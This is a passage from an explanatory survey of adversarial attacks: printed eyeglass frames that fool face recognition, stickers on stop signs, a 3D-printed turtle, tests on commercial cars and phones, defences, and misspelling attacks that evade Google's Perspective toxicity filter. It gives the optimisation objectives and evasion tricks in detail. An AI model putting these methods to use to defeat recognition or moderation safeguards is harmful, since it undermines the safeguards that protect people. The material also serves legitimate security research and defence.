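Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied patterns for vehicle roofs seen from the air. In simulation, restricting the pattern to colours measured from a real printer made the attack stronger against some models and weaker against others. They wrongly say that the 2016 score relied on a fixed palette instead of a measurement of the printer; the 2016 team photographed its own printed palette.

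### The combined objective

For impersonation, the program looks for the pattern r that minimises

Σ L(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r), where the sum covers every photograph x in the set X.

- X is the set of photographs of the attacker, and x + r is one of them with the patterned frames drawn on.
- L is the loss when the target t, the person the attacker wants to be taken for, counts as the correct answer.
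- TV(r) is the total variation, and NPS(r) is the non-printability score.
- κ₁ and κ₂ set how much smoothness and printability matter relative to fooling the network. The researchers used 0.15 and 0.25.

For dodging, the program uses −L(x + r, c) instead, where c is the attacker's true identity. Minimising this lowers the network's confidence in that identity.

The two weights worked well enough, but the researchers did not have time to try many others. With about 30 photographs, a laptop took roughly 53 seconds per step, so a full run of 300 steps took nearly four and a half hours.

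The penalty keeps the pattern near printable colours, but a printer also shifts the colours it can make. A requested red may print slightly browner. The researchers used their palette to record how each requested colour printed. Before printing a pattern, they replaced each colour with the one whose printed result would be closest to it.

### Results on image files

Before printing anything, Sharif and colleagues drew the frames onto existing photographs. Dodging worked in every attempt on all three networks. Impersonation of randomly chosen targets worked in every attempt on the ten-person and 143-person networks, and in 91.67% of attempts on the celebrity network (55 of 60, from 20 attackers with three photographs each).

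The researchers suspected that the celebrity network was harder to fool because it recognizes so many people. The search may have to pass through regions that belong to other celebrities on the way from one face to another.

These rates are for an easier task than the physical trial. The program seems to have fitted each pattern to a single photograph, and the researchers describe the printing constraints only when they discuss the physical trial.

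### The physical trial

Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer wore the frames themselves. (Reiter, the fourth author, lived too far away.) They stood at a fixed distance from a Canon camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each of them sat for five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs:

1. No frames. These photographs were the set X from which the program designed the patterns.
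2. Frames for dodging the ten-person network.
3. Frames for dodging the 143-person network.
4. Frames for impersonating a randomly chosen target on the ten-person network.
5. Frames for impersonating a randomly chosen target on the 143-person network.

An ordinary inkjet printer produced the patterns on glossy photo paper for about $0.22 a pair. The wearers cut them out and attached them to real glasses. Both networks correctly identified all three people in every photograph taken without the printed frames, with an average probability above 0.85.

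The table gives the full results. "Success" is the share of photographs in which the wearer achieved the goal, and the probabilities are averages over all the photographs in a session.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging success | Probability of true identity when dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation success | Success with a threshold | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
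| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | 0.01 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% | 0.78 |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | 0.03 | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% | 0.75 |
| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00% | 0.35 | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | 0.03 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | below 0.01 | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% | 0.08 |
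| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | below 0.01 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

The last figure is probably a misprint. The paper's text gives 0.99 for Carson Daly, which fits better because every one of those photographs also passed a threshold of 0.90.

Dodging almost always worked, but impersonation worked either most of the time or hardly at all. The two low figures match 5 of 31 photographs for Clive Owen and 6 of 37 for Colin Powell. Resemblance doesn't obviously explain the difference. Bauer, a 41-year-old white man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in most photographs, while Sharif mostly failed to pass as another man. The researchers guessed that some targets are particularly hard for some people to impersonate, and thought a better attack might succeed more often.

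### The wearer who needed larger frames

According to the paper's summary, all three wearers dodged recognition at least 80% of the time, but Sharif needed larger frames to do this against the ten-person network. With the standard frames, the network recognised him in every photograph. The larger frames covered 10% of the image and are more conspicuous. He also needed them for his few successes at impersonating Clive Owen.

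The likely reason is that Sharif was the only person who wore glasses in that network's training photographs. The researchers conjectured that the network had learned to associate glasses with him, which made it hard for him to avoid being recognized while wearing a pair.

If so, the same quirk should have helped Bhagavatula, whose randomly assigned target on that network was Sharif. Her 88% success rate may be partly due to the presence of glasses, whatever their colours. The comparison photographs showed people without any frames, so the trial can't separate the effect of wearing glasses from that of the optimised colours. A session with plain or randomly patterned frames would have shown how much the colours contributed.

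The optimised pattern probably caused most of the successful dodging in the physical trial. For its 2019 article, the team trained similar networks and digitally added patterned frames that were not designed to fool them. The wearer escaped recognition 7.81% of the time on a ten-person network and 26.87% of the time on a 143-person one, far below the rates in the physical trial.

### What a threshold changes

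So far, an attack has counted as a success if the network ranked the target first, however low the target's probability. An operator would normally accept a match only above a minimum probability. Sharif and colleagues chose thresholds based on how the networks performed on ordinary photographs.

With a threshold of 0.85, the ten-person network accepted 92.31% of correct matches and never accepted a stranger or the wrong person by accident. For the 143-person network, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.90, which accepted 92.01% of correct matches and 0.4% of wrong ones. A threshold strict enough to reject every wrong match would have accepted only 41.42% of correct ones, and the researchers judged such a system unusable.

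The thresholds stopped both of the weak impersonations in every photograph. Without the thresholds, these had succeeded one time in six, which the researchers pointed out might be enough against a door that allows unlimited attempts. Bauer's success as Milla Jovovich fell from 87.87% to 48.48%, and Bhagavatula's as Sharif fell from 88% to 75%. The other two impersonations stayed at 100%.

A threshold does not protect against dodging. Someone trying to avoid recognition by a surveillance camera succeeds if the system returns either "no match" or the wrong name, and a stricter threshold makes "no match" more common.

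### How far the results reach

The trial shows that a cheap printed object can make a good face recognition network misidentify a real person, and sometimes identify the wearer with high confidence as a specific person chosen by the attacker. This finding was new, and it doesn't need a large sample because one clear success proves that the attack is possible.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work. The table rests on hundreds of photographs, but photographs from one session show the same face, frames and room, so they are not independent tests. There were only six impersonations, four of which worked in most photographs. If these were six random draws from all possible pairs of wearer and target, the true share of pairs that work could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. But the draws weren't random, because the wearers were three colleagues who knew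 what the experiment was for and how to hold still for it.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The photographs used to design the frames and those used to test them came from similar sessions, with controlled lighting and a fixed distance. Sharif and colleagues say these conditions are realistic for a camera inside a building with controlled access, but not for one on a street. Komkov and Petiushko list fixed lighting, face angle and background as a drawback of the early eyeglass attacks, although the 2016 wearers moved their heads a little.

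The attackers also had complete knowledge of the network because they had trained its final stage themselves. That is reasonable for a worst-case test, but a burglar would have to steal the building's face-recognition model or find a substitute that behaves similarly. The physical trial didn't test whether frames made for one network fool another.

The researchers tried to make the frames inconspicuous. The frames have an ordinary shape, but blotches of colour cover the fronts. No one outside the team judged how noticeable they were, so the claim that a guard would suspect nothing was untested in 2016. The researchers acknowledged that only a study with human participants could settle the question, and they left it for later.

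### Avoiding face detection

Most face-recognition systems find the faces in a picture before identifying anyone. If a system doesn't detect a person's face, there is no wrong name that might implicate somebody else or raise suspicion. Sharif and colleagues therefore also attacked the Viola-Jones detector, the most widely used face detector at the time.

This detector runs each region of a picture through a series of increasingly complex classifiers and discards the region as soon as one rejects it, so an attacker has to fool only one. The classifiers use hard thresholds, which don't provide a usable gradient, so the researchers replaced each threshold with a smooth curve, much as later attackers did against thermometer encoding.

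Changing only the face prevented its detection in 19 of 20 photographs, but the average change was 16.06 per pixel, summed over the three colour channels, and was often plainly visible. The researchers then digitally added accessories, including glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses and a winter hat, before running the attack. All 20 faces went undetected, with an average change of only 3.01. They did not test either version in front of a camera.

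### The test on Face++

Face++ was a commercial face recognition service. Customers uploaded labelled photographs, the company trained a model on them, and customers could then send the model new pictures. Sharif and colleagues uploaded the photographs they had used to train their ten-person network. They couldn't see the resulting model or compute its gradients. For each picture, the service returned only the three most likely people, with a confidence score for each.

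Dodging turned out to be too easy to be interesting, since randomly coloured glasses worked immediately on several photographs. For impersonation, the researchers used particle swarm optimisation, a search method loosely modelled on a flock of birds. It starts with 25 random pairs of glasses with smooth colour variations. In each round, every pair's colours move partly towards the best version of that pair so far and partly towards the best pair that any member of the swarm has found, with some randomness added. The search tries to minimise

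rank of the target × (top confidence score ÷ target's confidence score).

If the target is third with a score of 10 and the leader has 60, the value is 3 × 6, or 18. It reaches its minimum of 1 when the target comes first. If the target isn't among the three names, the value is fixed at 50, which gives the search no direction. The program then first tries to impersonate someone on the list, since the real target may appear there along the way.

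The researchers tried four impersonations, three times each, and all 12 runs succeeded. They chose two of the attacker-target pairs at random and the other two because Face++ did not at first list the target among its top three matches.

| Person in the photograph | Target | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clive Owen | Bauer | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Bhagavatula | 134 |
| A laboratory volunteer | Sharif | 25 |
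| The same volunteer | Clive Owen | 59 |

These query counts are small for an attack without gradients, and far below the 50,000 free queries that Face++ allowed each user per month. They are small partly because the model could recognize only ten people. The quickest case may also have benefited from the glasses problem, since its target, Sharif, was the only person who wore glasses in the training photographs. It took 25 queries, the number used in a single round with 25 pairs, so the attack needed hardly any searching.

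The researchers kept the changes within the outline of a pair of glasses so that someone could print them, but never printed them themselves. Press reports blurred the distinction between printable and printed glasses. Identity Week's *Glasses confuse face recognition* reported that two wearers had tricked Face++ about 90% of the time, but Bauer and Bhagavatula got those results on the team's own ten-person network. Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition* reported the "same level of success" against the software behind Alibaba's "smile-to-pay" feature, though it added further down that the researchers had edited the glasses onto pictures and that real-world success could be lower.

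## Later tests of printed patterns and eyewear in front of real cameras

The wearers in the 2016 trial stood in one room under steady light and moved their heads only slightly. Later experiments varied the light, angle and distance, and some tested products that people can buy. The eyeglass team ran one of the harder trials.

### Frames drawn by a generator

In their 2019 article, Sharif and colleagues trained a neural network, the generator, to draw glasses that fool a face recognition network and also look like real designs. They had previously adjusted the colours of each pair directly.

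They collected 26,520 pictures through web searches and kept the 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background. They then copied the pattern of each pair onto one fixed frame shape, twice per picture, which gave 16,680 examples. Training involves three networks:

- The generator turns 25 random numbers into a picture of patterned glasses, so new numbers give a new pattern.
- The discriminator tries to tell generated glasses from real designs.
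- The face recognition network, which doesn't change, classifies photographs of the attacker with the generated glasses drawn on.

The generator and discriminator first train against each other until the generator draws realistic glasses. The attack then updates the two networks in turn. For the generator, the program computes one gradient that makes the glasses look more real to the discriminator and another that makes the face recognition network err. It scales both to the same length and combines them:

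update = 0.25 × realism gradient + 0.75 × misclassification gradient.

For dodging, the misclassification gradient raises 1 − 2p, the total probability of all the wrong identities minus the probability p of the right one. For impersonation, it raises 2p − 1, where p is now the target's probability. Training stops once the glasses fool the network, or after one pass through the examples, because longer runs produced conspicuous patterns.

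### Moving heads and changing light

The team trained four new networks on photographs with and without added glasses, to reduce the effect that plain glasses may have had in 2016. Two networks used the 2016 design, and two used a smaller one called OpenFace. Generated patterns that were not optimised to fool anything caused dodging in 3% to 22% of digital tests, depending on the network.

The same three wearers moved their heads up and down, side to side and in a circle. They had first posed in 3D-printed glasses with green dots, which the program used to work out how the glasses sat at each angle. For each attack, the team generated 48 patterns and printed the one that worked best on image files.

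On average, the wearers dodged recognition in 97% of video stills, compared with 67% for the 2016 method. Nearly all of the improvement came from Sharif, whose average over the four networks rose from 9% to 95%. The average for the other two wearers rose from 95% to 99%.

Impersonation succeeded in 68% of stills on average, compared with 31% for the older method. The 68% overstates the success rate, because the team picked another random target whenever an impersonation failed. They made 22 attempts to get the 12 results in the average, and one of those 12, Bhagavatula's impersonation of the actor Daniel Radcliffe, worked in only 3% of stills. In eight of the 12, more than a fifth of the stills also passed the network's confidence threshold.

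In a separate test, the wearers kept their heads still while a lamp varied the light from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to a bright shop. The program used a learned model of how each printed colour looked at different light levels. Dodging succeeded in 96% of stills and impersonation in 61%. Without this model, Sharif's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%.

Head angle mattered more than light. On the networks with the 2016 design, the odds of success fell by about 6% for each degree that a wearer turned or tilted away from the camera, roughly halving at 10 degrees. On OpenFace, however, tilting the head up or down made success more likely. The experiment did not test faces in profile or combine head movement with changing light.

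The glasses also worked to some extent on networks they were not made for. Stills that fooled a network of the 2016 design also fooled OpenFace 44% to 52% of the time, and stills that fooled OpenFace also fooled the 2016 design 20% to 28% of the time. Both designs are now old, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

### Shared glasses, and whether people notice them

An attacker might prefer ready-made glasses to a pattern computed for one face. Sharif and colleagues trained generators on photographs of 100 people and tested the resulting patterns on the other 43 people that each of the larger networks was trained to recognize. When people could choose from ten pairs, 92% could avoid recognition by one network and 94% by the other.

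These tests were digital, with the glasses drawn onto photographs. The researchers chose the ten pairs by how well they worked on the test photographs, which probably raised the rates. A wearer would also have to know which of the ten pairs to put on.

The 2016 article left open whether anyone would notice the patterns. For the later article, 301 people in the United States each marked 30 pictures of glasses as real or designed by an algorithm. They marked 61% of the real designs as real, compared with 45% of the generated designs meant for printing and 34% of those made with the 2016 method. The most convincing 14% of the printable generated patterns were judged real as often as the most convincing half of the real designs.

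The new glasses therefore look more ordinary than the old ones, though people can still often tell them from real designs. But participants saw flat pictures of unworn glasses and knew that some were artificial. A guard who isn't looking for strange glasses might miss more of them, or find them odder on a face.

### Optimising over simulated conditions

Fitting a pattern to many photographs of one face is a special case of a more general method, expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it to make objects that fool a classifier from almost any side. The attacker chooses a range of conditions and looks for the altered colours x′ that maximise

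the average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ].

Here x is the object's original colouring, and t is one random set of conditions, such as an angle and a light level. P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target category. LAB is a colour scale on which colours an equal distance apart look about equally different to people. The last term therefore penalises visible changes, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

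For a 3D-printed turtle, the program repeats these steps:

1. Choose random angles, distances, backgrounds, light levels and printing errors.
2. Compute how the turtle would look under each set of conditions, 40 at a time.
3. Calculate how changing each point on the shell would affect the classifier's answer in each picture.
4. Average the results and adjust the colours.

Step 3 is easy because, for a fixed angle and light, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of points on the surface plus a constant. The averaging in step 4 mostly cancels out changes that depend on exact pixel positions, because they help in some pictures and hurt in others. The same averaging later defeated the defence that randomly resized images.

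The simulations for the printed objects covered every rotation, brightness from half to double, and errors of up to 30% in each colour channel. Distance varied much less, from 2.5 to 3.0 units. Athalye and colleagues point out that a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change, and that the method is not guaranteed to work outside that range.

### Photographs, a turtle and stop signs

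Three early trials used different methods to prepare adversarial examples for the camera. The results can't be used to rank these methods because the classifiers and definitions of success differed.

| Object | Preparation for the camera | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs (2016) | None | Phone pictures taken roughly straight on | 64% misclassified, against 20% of unaltered prints |
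| 3D-printed turtle (2017) | Simulated angles, light and printing errors | 100 photographs from many angles | 82% "rifle", 16% other errors, 2% correct |
| 3D-printed baseball (2017) | Same as the turtle | 100 photographs from many angles | 59% "espresso", 31% other errors, 10% correct |
| Stop sign with stickers (2017) | Real photographs plus simulated changes | Video from a car moving at up to 20 mph | 84.8% "speed limit 45" |

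Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. In their best result, which used the single-step fast gradient sign method and changed each pixel value by at most 16/255, photographing the prints undid only 12.5% of the attacks that had worked on the digital files. When the limit was 2/255, it undid 61.1%.

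A more refined attack survived printing and photographing much less often. It took many small steps towards the category that the classifier ranked least likely, and cut accuracy on the image files to 1%. After printing and photographing, accuracy was back at 60%, not far below the 71% for unaltered prints. The many-step attacks did even worse on pictures chosen because the altered files had produced wrong answers with especially high confidence. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that this high confidence depends on subtle combinations of pixel values, which the printer and camera destroy.

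An invisible change can therefore survive printing, although the eyeglass team had reason to doubt this in 2016. A high success rate on image files does not reliably predict whether it will. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with six images and found that printing was the main obstacle. Ordinary attacks with budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 failed after printing. When the attack computed its loss from the classifier's outputs on printed and photographed images, accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

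The turtle trial showed that a physical attack can still work when the camera angle changes. The classifier had correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it didn't label the altered turtle a rifle, it often chose a related label, such as revolver or holster. But the attackers printed only two objects, had full access to the classifier, and chose the camera positions by walking around.

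Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, doubted that simulation could capture everything a camera does. They photographed real stop signs at various distances and angles, added simulated changes in brightness and position, and searched for one pattern that fooled the classifier in all the pictures. To find which areas affected the classifier most, they first let the program alter the whole sign while favouring changes to few pixels. Then they confined the pattern to black and white stickers on those areas, shaped to pass for graffiti.

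In stationary tests from 15 positions, abstract stickers made one network classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. They made another network classify it as the chosen speed limit sign 80% of the time. Stickers that spelled out words succeeded in 10 of the 15 positions.

The researchers had trained both networks themselves, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the success rates of the abstract stickers fell to 70% and 60%. A car must also find the sign before classifying it, using a different kind of program called a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites experiments in which these altered signs did not fool the leading detectors of the time, though Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their attack could fool a detector.

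### Altered signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, although the researchers had no access to its model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) had far fewer successes in a broader test, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which was published at a security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands and put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to stop the cars from recognising them.

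The team rebuilt three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues', and designed each separately against two public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The researchers tested each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in sunshine. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign on every run. In the other two, the attack hid a stop sign from the same car model on every run.

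The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tried their attacks on other academic models. One of the two successes used the 2017 stop-sign attack, whose reported transfer rate was only 18.9%. So a commercial system can be easier to fool than an academic one, but an attacker can't tell in advance which commercial systems will be.

Wang and colleagues think memory explains part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded as if the sign were there. Stickers meant to hide a sign from such a car have to work during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign after recognizing it once.

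Suppose the approach has several stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack works with probability fᵢ in stretch i. Then:

- Hiding a real sign succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.
- Making a fake sign appear succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

If an attack always fails in one half of the approach to a sign and always works in the other, its average success rate is 50%. It would always make a fake sign appear at some point, but would never hide a real one for the whole approach. On the detector it was designed for, the 2017 stop-sign attack worked almost every time from beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8%, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach was 6.6%.

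These estimates depend heavily on how fast a car memorises a sign, and the tests showed only that one second is enough. At 30 mph, a 30-metre approach contains about two one-second stretches, or about 45 stretches of a twentieth of a second. An attack with a 90% chance of working in each stretch would hide the sign in 79% of approaches if the stretches lasted one second, but in fewer than 1% if they lasted a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range. Their formula also treats the stretches as independent, so it underestimates how often the sign stays hidden if an attack that works in one stretch tends to work in the next.

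Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car model without it resisted all six attacks and the model that failed to see the stop signs had memory. In many of the 28 failures, the patterns may not have transferred to the car's detector.

### Printed glasses and phones

The best-known commercial test of printed eyewear is a January 2021 demonstration by RealAI, a Chinese AI security company. Its researchers used a photograph of a phone's owner to compute a pattern for the area around the eyes, then stuck the printout to a pair of glasses. The company said that a person wearing the glasses unlocked 19 Android phones within about 15 minutes. The only other phone tested, an iPhone 11, stayed locked.

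If the account is right, the attack carried over to most of the phones even though the attackers didn't have the phones' face-recognition models. An attacker holding a phone controls the distance, angle and light, unlike a passer-by in front of a surveillance camera. The company's demonstration was not a published experiment, and it's unclear how often plain glasses or a printed photograph of the owner would have worked.

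The iPhone probably resisted the attack because Face ID projects more than 30,000 dots of infrared light to measure the shape of the face, which a flat printed pattern does not reproduce. Many Android phones of the time relied on an ordinary front camera.

### Training against worn and attached objects

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing, the two best-established defences for image files, do poorly against worn objects. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested both on a network that recognises ten people's faces, using the 2016 attack and its frame shape. The best adversarially trained version classified fewer than 70% of unaltered faces correctly, about 20 percentage points below the original network, and fewer than 40% under a strong attack. With randomised smoothing, accuracy under attack was below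 20% and often close to zero.

The likely reason is that these defences prepare a network for small changes across the whole picture, while glasses make large changes to a small part of it. The same networks held up much better against the small changes they had been trained for. On stop signs with stickers, randomised smoothing kept accuracy slightly over 60% under strong attacks, while adversarial training stayed below 50%.

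Wu and colleagues trained networks to resist an adversarial rectangle. The attacker may put a rectangle of a fixed size anywhere in the picture and fill it with any colours. During training, the program searches for the position where the rectangle increases the network's error most, then runs PGD on the pixels inside. The network learns to classify the picture correctly despite the rectangle, so it can't rely too much on any one small area.

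The rectangle doesn't have to match the shape of the object. Wu and colleagues report that this training made networks highly robust to both the eyeglass and the stop-sign attacks. They tested only glasses and stickers drawn onto image files. That should make the test harder for the defence, because printing and photographing a pattern can make the attack weaker. But an attacker could use an object larger than the rectangle, or several objects at once.

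*FACESEC* (2021) tested five face recognition systems against digital changes and simulated worn objects, while varying what the attacker knew and wanted. Patterned face masks were usually among the most effective attacks, even on adversarially trained networks. A mask covers far more of the face than glasses do, so a defence that works against glasses may not work against masks.

### Infrared lenses and patterned clothing

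Shops also sell "anti-facial-recognition" glasses that absorb or reflect infrared light, which people can't see. These glasses can only affect cameras that use infrared, whereas adversarial patterns mislead the classifier with visible colours.

CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026) describes a test by IPVM, a security research outlet, in which five video-based face recognition systems all identified a person wearing infrared-blocking glasses. The glasses did no better than ordinary sunglasses. This account is second-hand, comes from a company that sells face recognition, and contradicts itself about whether Face ID recognises the wearer or can be blocked by the lenses. The main result is still plausible because most cameras use visible light in the daytime, but such glasses might have more effect at night, when many security cameras switch to infrared lamps.

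The failure of these infrared-blocking glasses and the laboratory success of adversarial patterns are separate results, and neither is evidence about the other method.

*Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) describes labels such as Urban Privacy, from Leipzig, that sell clothing with large prints meant to confuse recognition software. Experts quoted there caution that the effect varies with the system and the conditions. The security researcher Bill Swearingen spoke about such patterns at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, and his crowdfunding campaign for adversarial clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of that month (Shared Security Podcast, *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*).

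The podcast's notes distinguish detecting a person from recognising a face. The difference matters to buyers because a shirt might stop a program from detecting a person, but a face recognition system usually crops out the shirt before identifying anyone.

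## Tests of a live text filter: Google's Perspective

Perspective is a free Google service that scores the toxicity of comments sent to it by websites. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are often written as percentages. Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, launched the service on 23 February 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw also opened a demonstration site where anyone could type in a sentence and see its score, so researchers could attack the live system without the company's help.

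### From human ratings to a score

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective grew out of work with the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected human labels for more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments and trained a classifier to spot personal attacks. The classifier did about as well as the combined judgement of three paid raters. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reports that, for Perspective itself, panels of ten people rated publishers' comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy".

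The score is an estimated probability, so it doesn't measure how severe the abuse is. MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017) reported informal tests from the day after the launch. "Trolls are stupid" scored 96%, while "You should be made into a lamp", an allusion to Nazi concentration camps, scored 4%. The second sentence contains no rude words, and nobody had altered it to fool the filter.

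Publishers decided how to use the scores. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, listed three uses at the launch: flagging comments for moderators, showing commenters the score as they typed, and letting readers sort comments by toxicity. The New York Times used the scores to flag comments for moderators. Its 14 moderators had to read about 12,000 comments a day, so only about 10% of articles were open to comments. Roberts reported in *New York Times Opens Up Comments With Google-backed AI* (2017) that the share would rise to 25% with the new tool. Adams, Jigsaw's product manager, said in the post *New York Times* (2018) that the number of such articles had tripled.

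In a controlled study with the publisher McClatchy, Jigsaw found that 40% of users changed their comment after seeing live feedback on it. But an attacker can also use this feedback, trying different spellings until the score drops.

### The test of February 2017

Hosseini and colleagues, at the University of Washington, posted their paper four days after the demonstration site opened. They had no access to the model or its training data. They took nine abusive phrases from the site's examples about climate change, Brexit and the US election, altered the insulting words, and checked the score. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, put a dot inside a word, or put spaces between all its letters.

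Here are three of the phrases, with the score for each version. The last column gives the score for a version with "not" added and the insult spelled normally.

| Original phrase | Edit | Original score | Score after the edit | Score with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…If you think differently you're an idiot." | "idiiot" | 84% | 20% | 73% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | "stuipd" | 89% | 17% | 83% |
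| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer…" | "st.upid" | 86% | 2% | 74% |

The edits lowered the average toxicity score of the nine phrases from 85% to 14%. Spacing out the letters of one word lowered one phrase's score from 79% to 17%.

An edit that worked in one sentence also worked in others. Hosseini and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could therefore compile a dictionary of successful misspellings and stop searching for new ones. Unlike transfer between models, this kind of reuse keeps the same target and changes only the sentence around the word. It makes the attack much less work, because one person can do the experimenting and everyone else can copy the spellings, although the operator can copy the list too.

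The researchers also found false positives. Adding "not" should have made the phrases much less abusive, but the average score fell only from 85% to 76%. These errors aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the right answer changes and the score barely does. "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%, which is hard to defend. Some of the other negated phrases, such as "They are not liberal idiots who are uneducated", are odd enough that a reader might still find them rude, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to rate them.

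### What the two errors suggest

The simple filter described earlier, which adds up a weight for each word, would make both mistakes. Suppose it turns the total, T, into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵀ). The three scores for the "idiot" sentence fit if the rest of the sentence contributes −1.39, "idiot" adds 3.04, "not" subtracts 0.66, and the unfamiliar string "idiiot" adds nothing:

| Ending | Total | Score |
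|---|---|---|
| "you're an idiot" | 1.65 | 84% |
| "you're an idiiot" | −1.39 | 20% |
| "you're not an idiot" | 0.99 | 73% |

Three adjustable weights can fit almost any three scores, so this proves little by itself. The other phrases are a better check. Eight of the nine gained a single "not", and in each, "not" would need a weight between −0.5 and −0.8. The real model was probably more complicated, but on these phrases it behaved much like a filter that adds up word weights. It had apparently learned the usual spellings of insults without learning that "not" reverses the meaning of what follows.

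Jigsaw largely agreed. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017), Adams welcomed the research and said that Perspective could detect only patterns similar to the toxic examples it had already seen. Users could submit corrections, which Jigsaw would use to improve the model. Hosseini and colleagues warned that attackers could poison the training data by submitting false corrections, but did not test this.

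The study is good evidence that the weakness existed, but it doesn't establish how common it was. The researchers picked nine phrases by hand, most of which scored high because of one or two obvious insults. They didn't sample systematically, measure a success rate, or report how many edits failed. Some edits must have failed, because the researchers describe Perspective as somewhat robust to random misspellings of toxic words.

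### Restoring the spelling

Within a year, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano ran a larger test, described in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018). They took 24 comments from the demonstration site that had scored above 60%. A program made 1,000 altered versions of each by replacing letters in the toxic words with lookalike symbols, inserting punctuation or spaces, and repeating letters. It altered about half the letters of those words in one set and nearly all of them in another.

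With half the letters altered, the average score was about 0.5 or lower for 18 of the 24 comments. With nearly all altered, this was true of 22. The edits were random, so an attacker who picked the most effective ones would presumably have lowered the scores further. But nobody checked whether people could still read the altered comments, and "i;;d-I0t_5" is hard to read.

The defence was a filter that ran before Perspective. It searched each comment for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms, allowing for lookalike characters, separators and repeated letters, and replaced each match with the plain spelling. This brought the average score to within 0.03 of the original for 21 comments in the first set and 20 in the second. The largest remaining gap was 0.26. Processing took about twice as long.

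These results overstate how well the filter works, because the researchers built its list of 23 terms from the same 24 comments they tested it on, so every word it had to find was already on the list. They also didn't test it on ordinary harmless comments, where approximate matching might turn an innocent word into an insult.

A second filter handled negation by deleting the negated phrase. "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" scored 86%, and "If they voted for Hilary they are" scored 25%. Adding "clever" to the end of the shortened sentence gave 24%, which is further evidence that the insult supplied most of the score.

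Jigsaw later addressed misspellings by changing the model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that reads a comment as bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store characters. At each position, it considers blocks of one to four bytes and learns how much weight to give each block size. It has no fixed vocabulary, so it never treats a misspelled word as "unknown".

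They tested the new model on English comments, replacing up to half of the letters with readable substitutes such as "4" or "@" for "a". It beat the existing Perspective and two other models at every level of alteration, but all four got worse as the alterations increased. Extra training on comments with 30% of their letters replaced restored the new model's normal accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues had doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word. This result suggests that training on a sample of variants can be enough, at least when the test uses the same kinds of substitution and nobody is choosing them to fool the model.

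Jigsaw began using the new model in December 2021, but only for ten newly supported languages. English still ran on an older model, though Lees and colleagues planned to move the remaining languages to the new one over time.

### An attack prepared on another model

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, attacked Perspective without using its scores to choose their edits. Their method had four steps:

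1. Train a substitute toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Alphabet had published.
2. Attack the substitute with HotFlip, a white-box method that uses the gradient to choose which character to replace.
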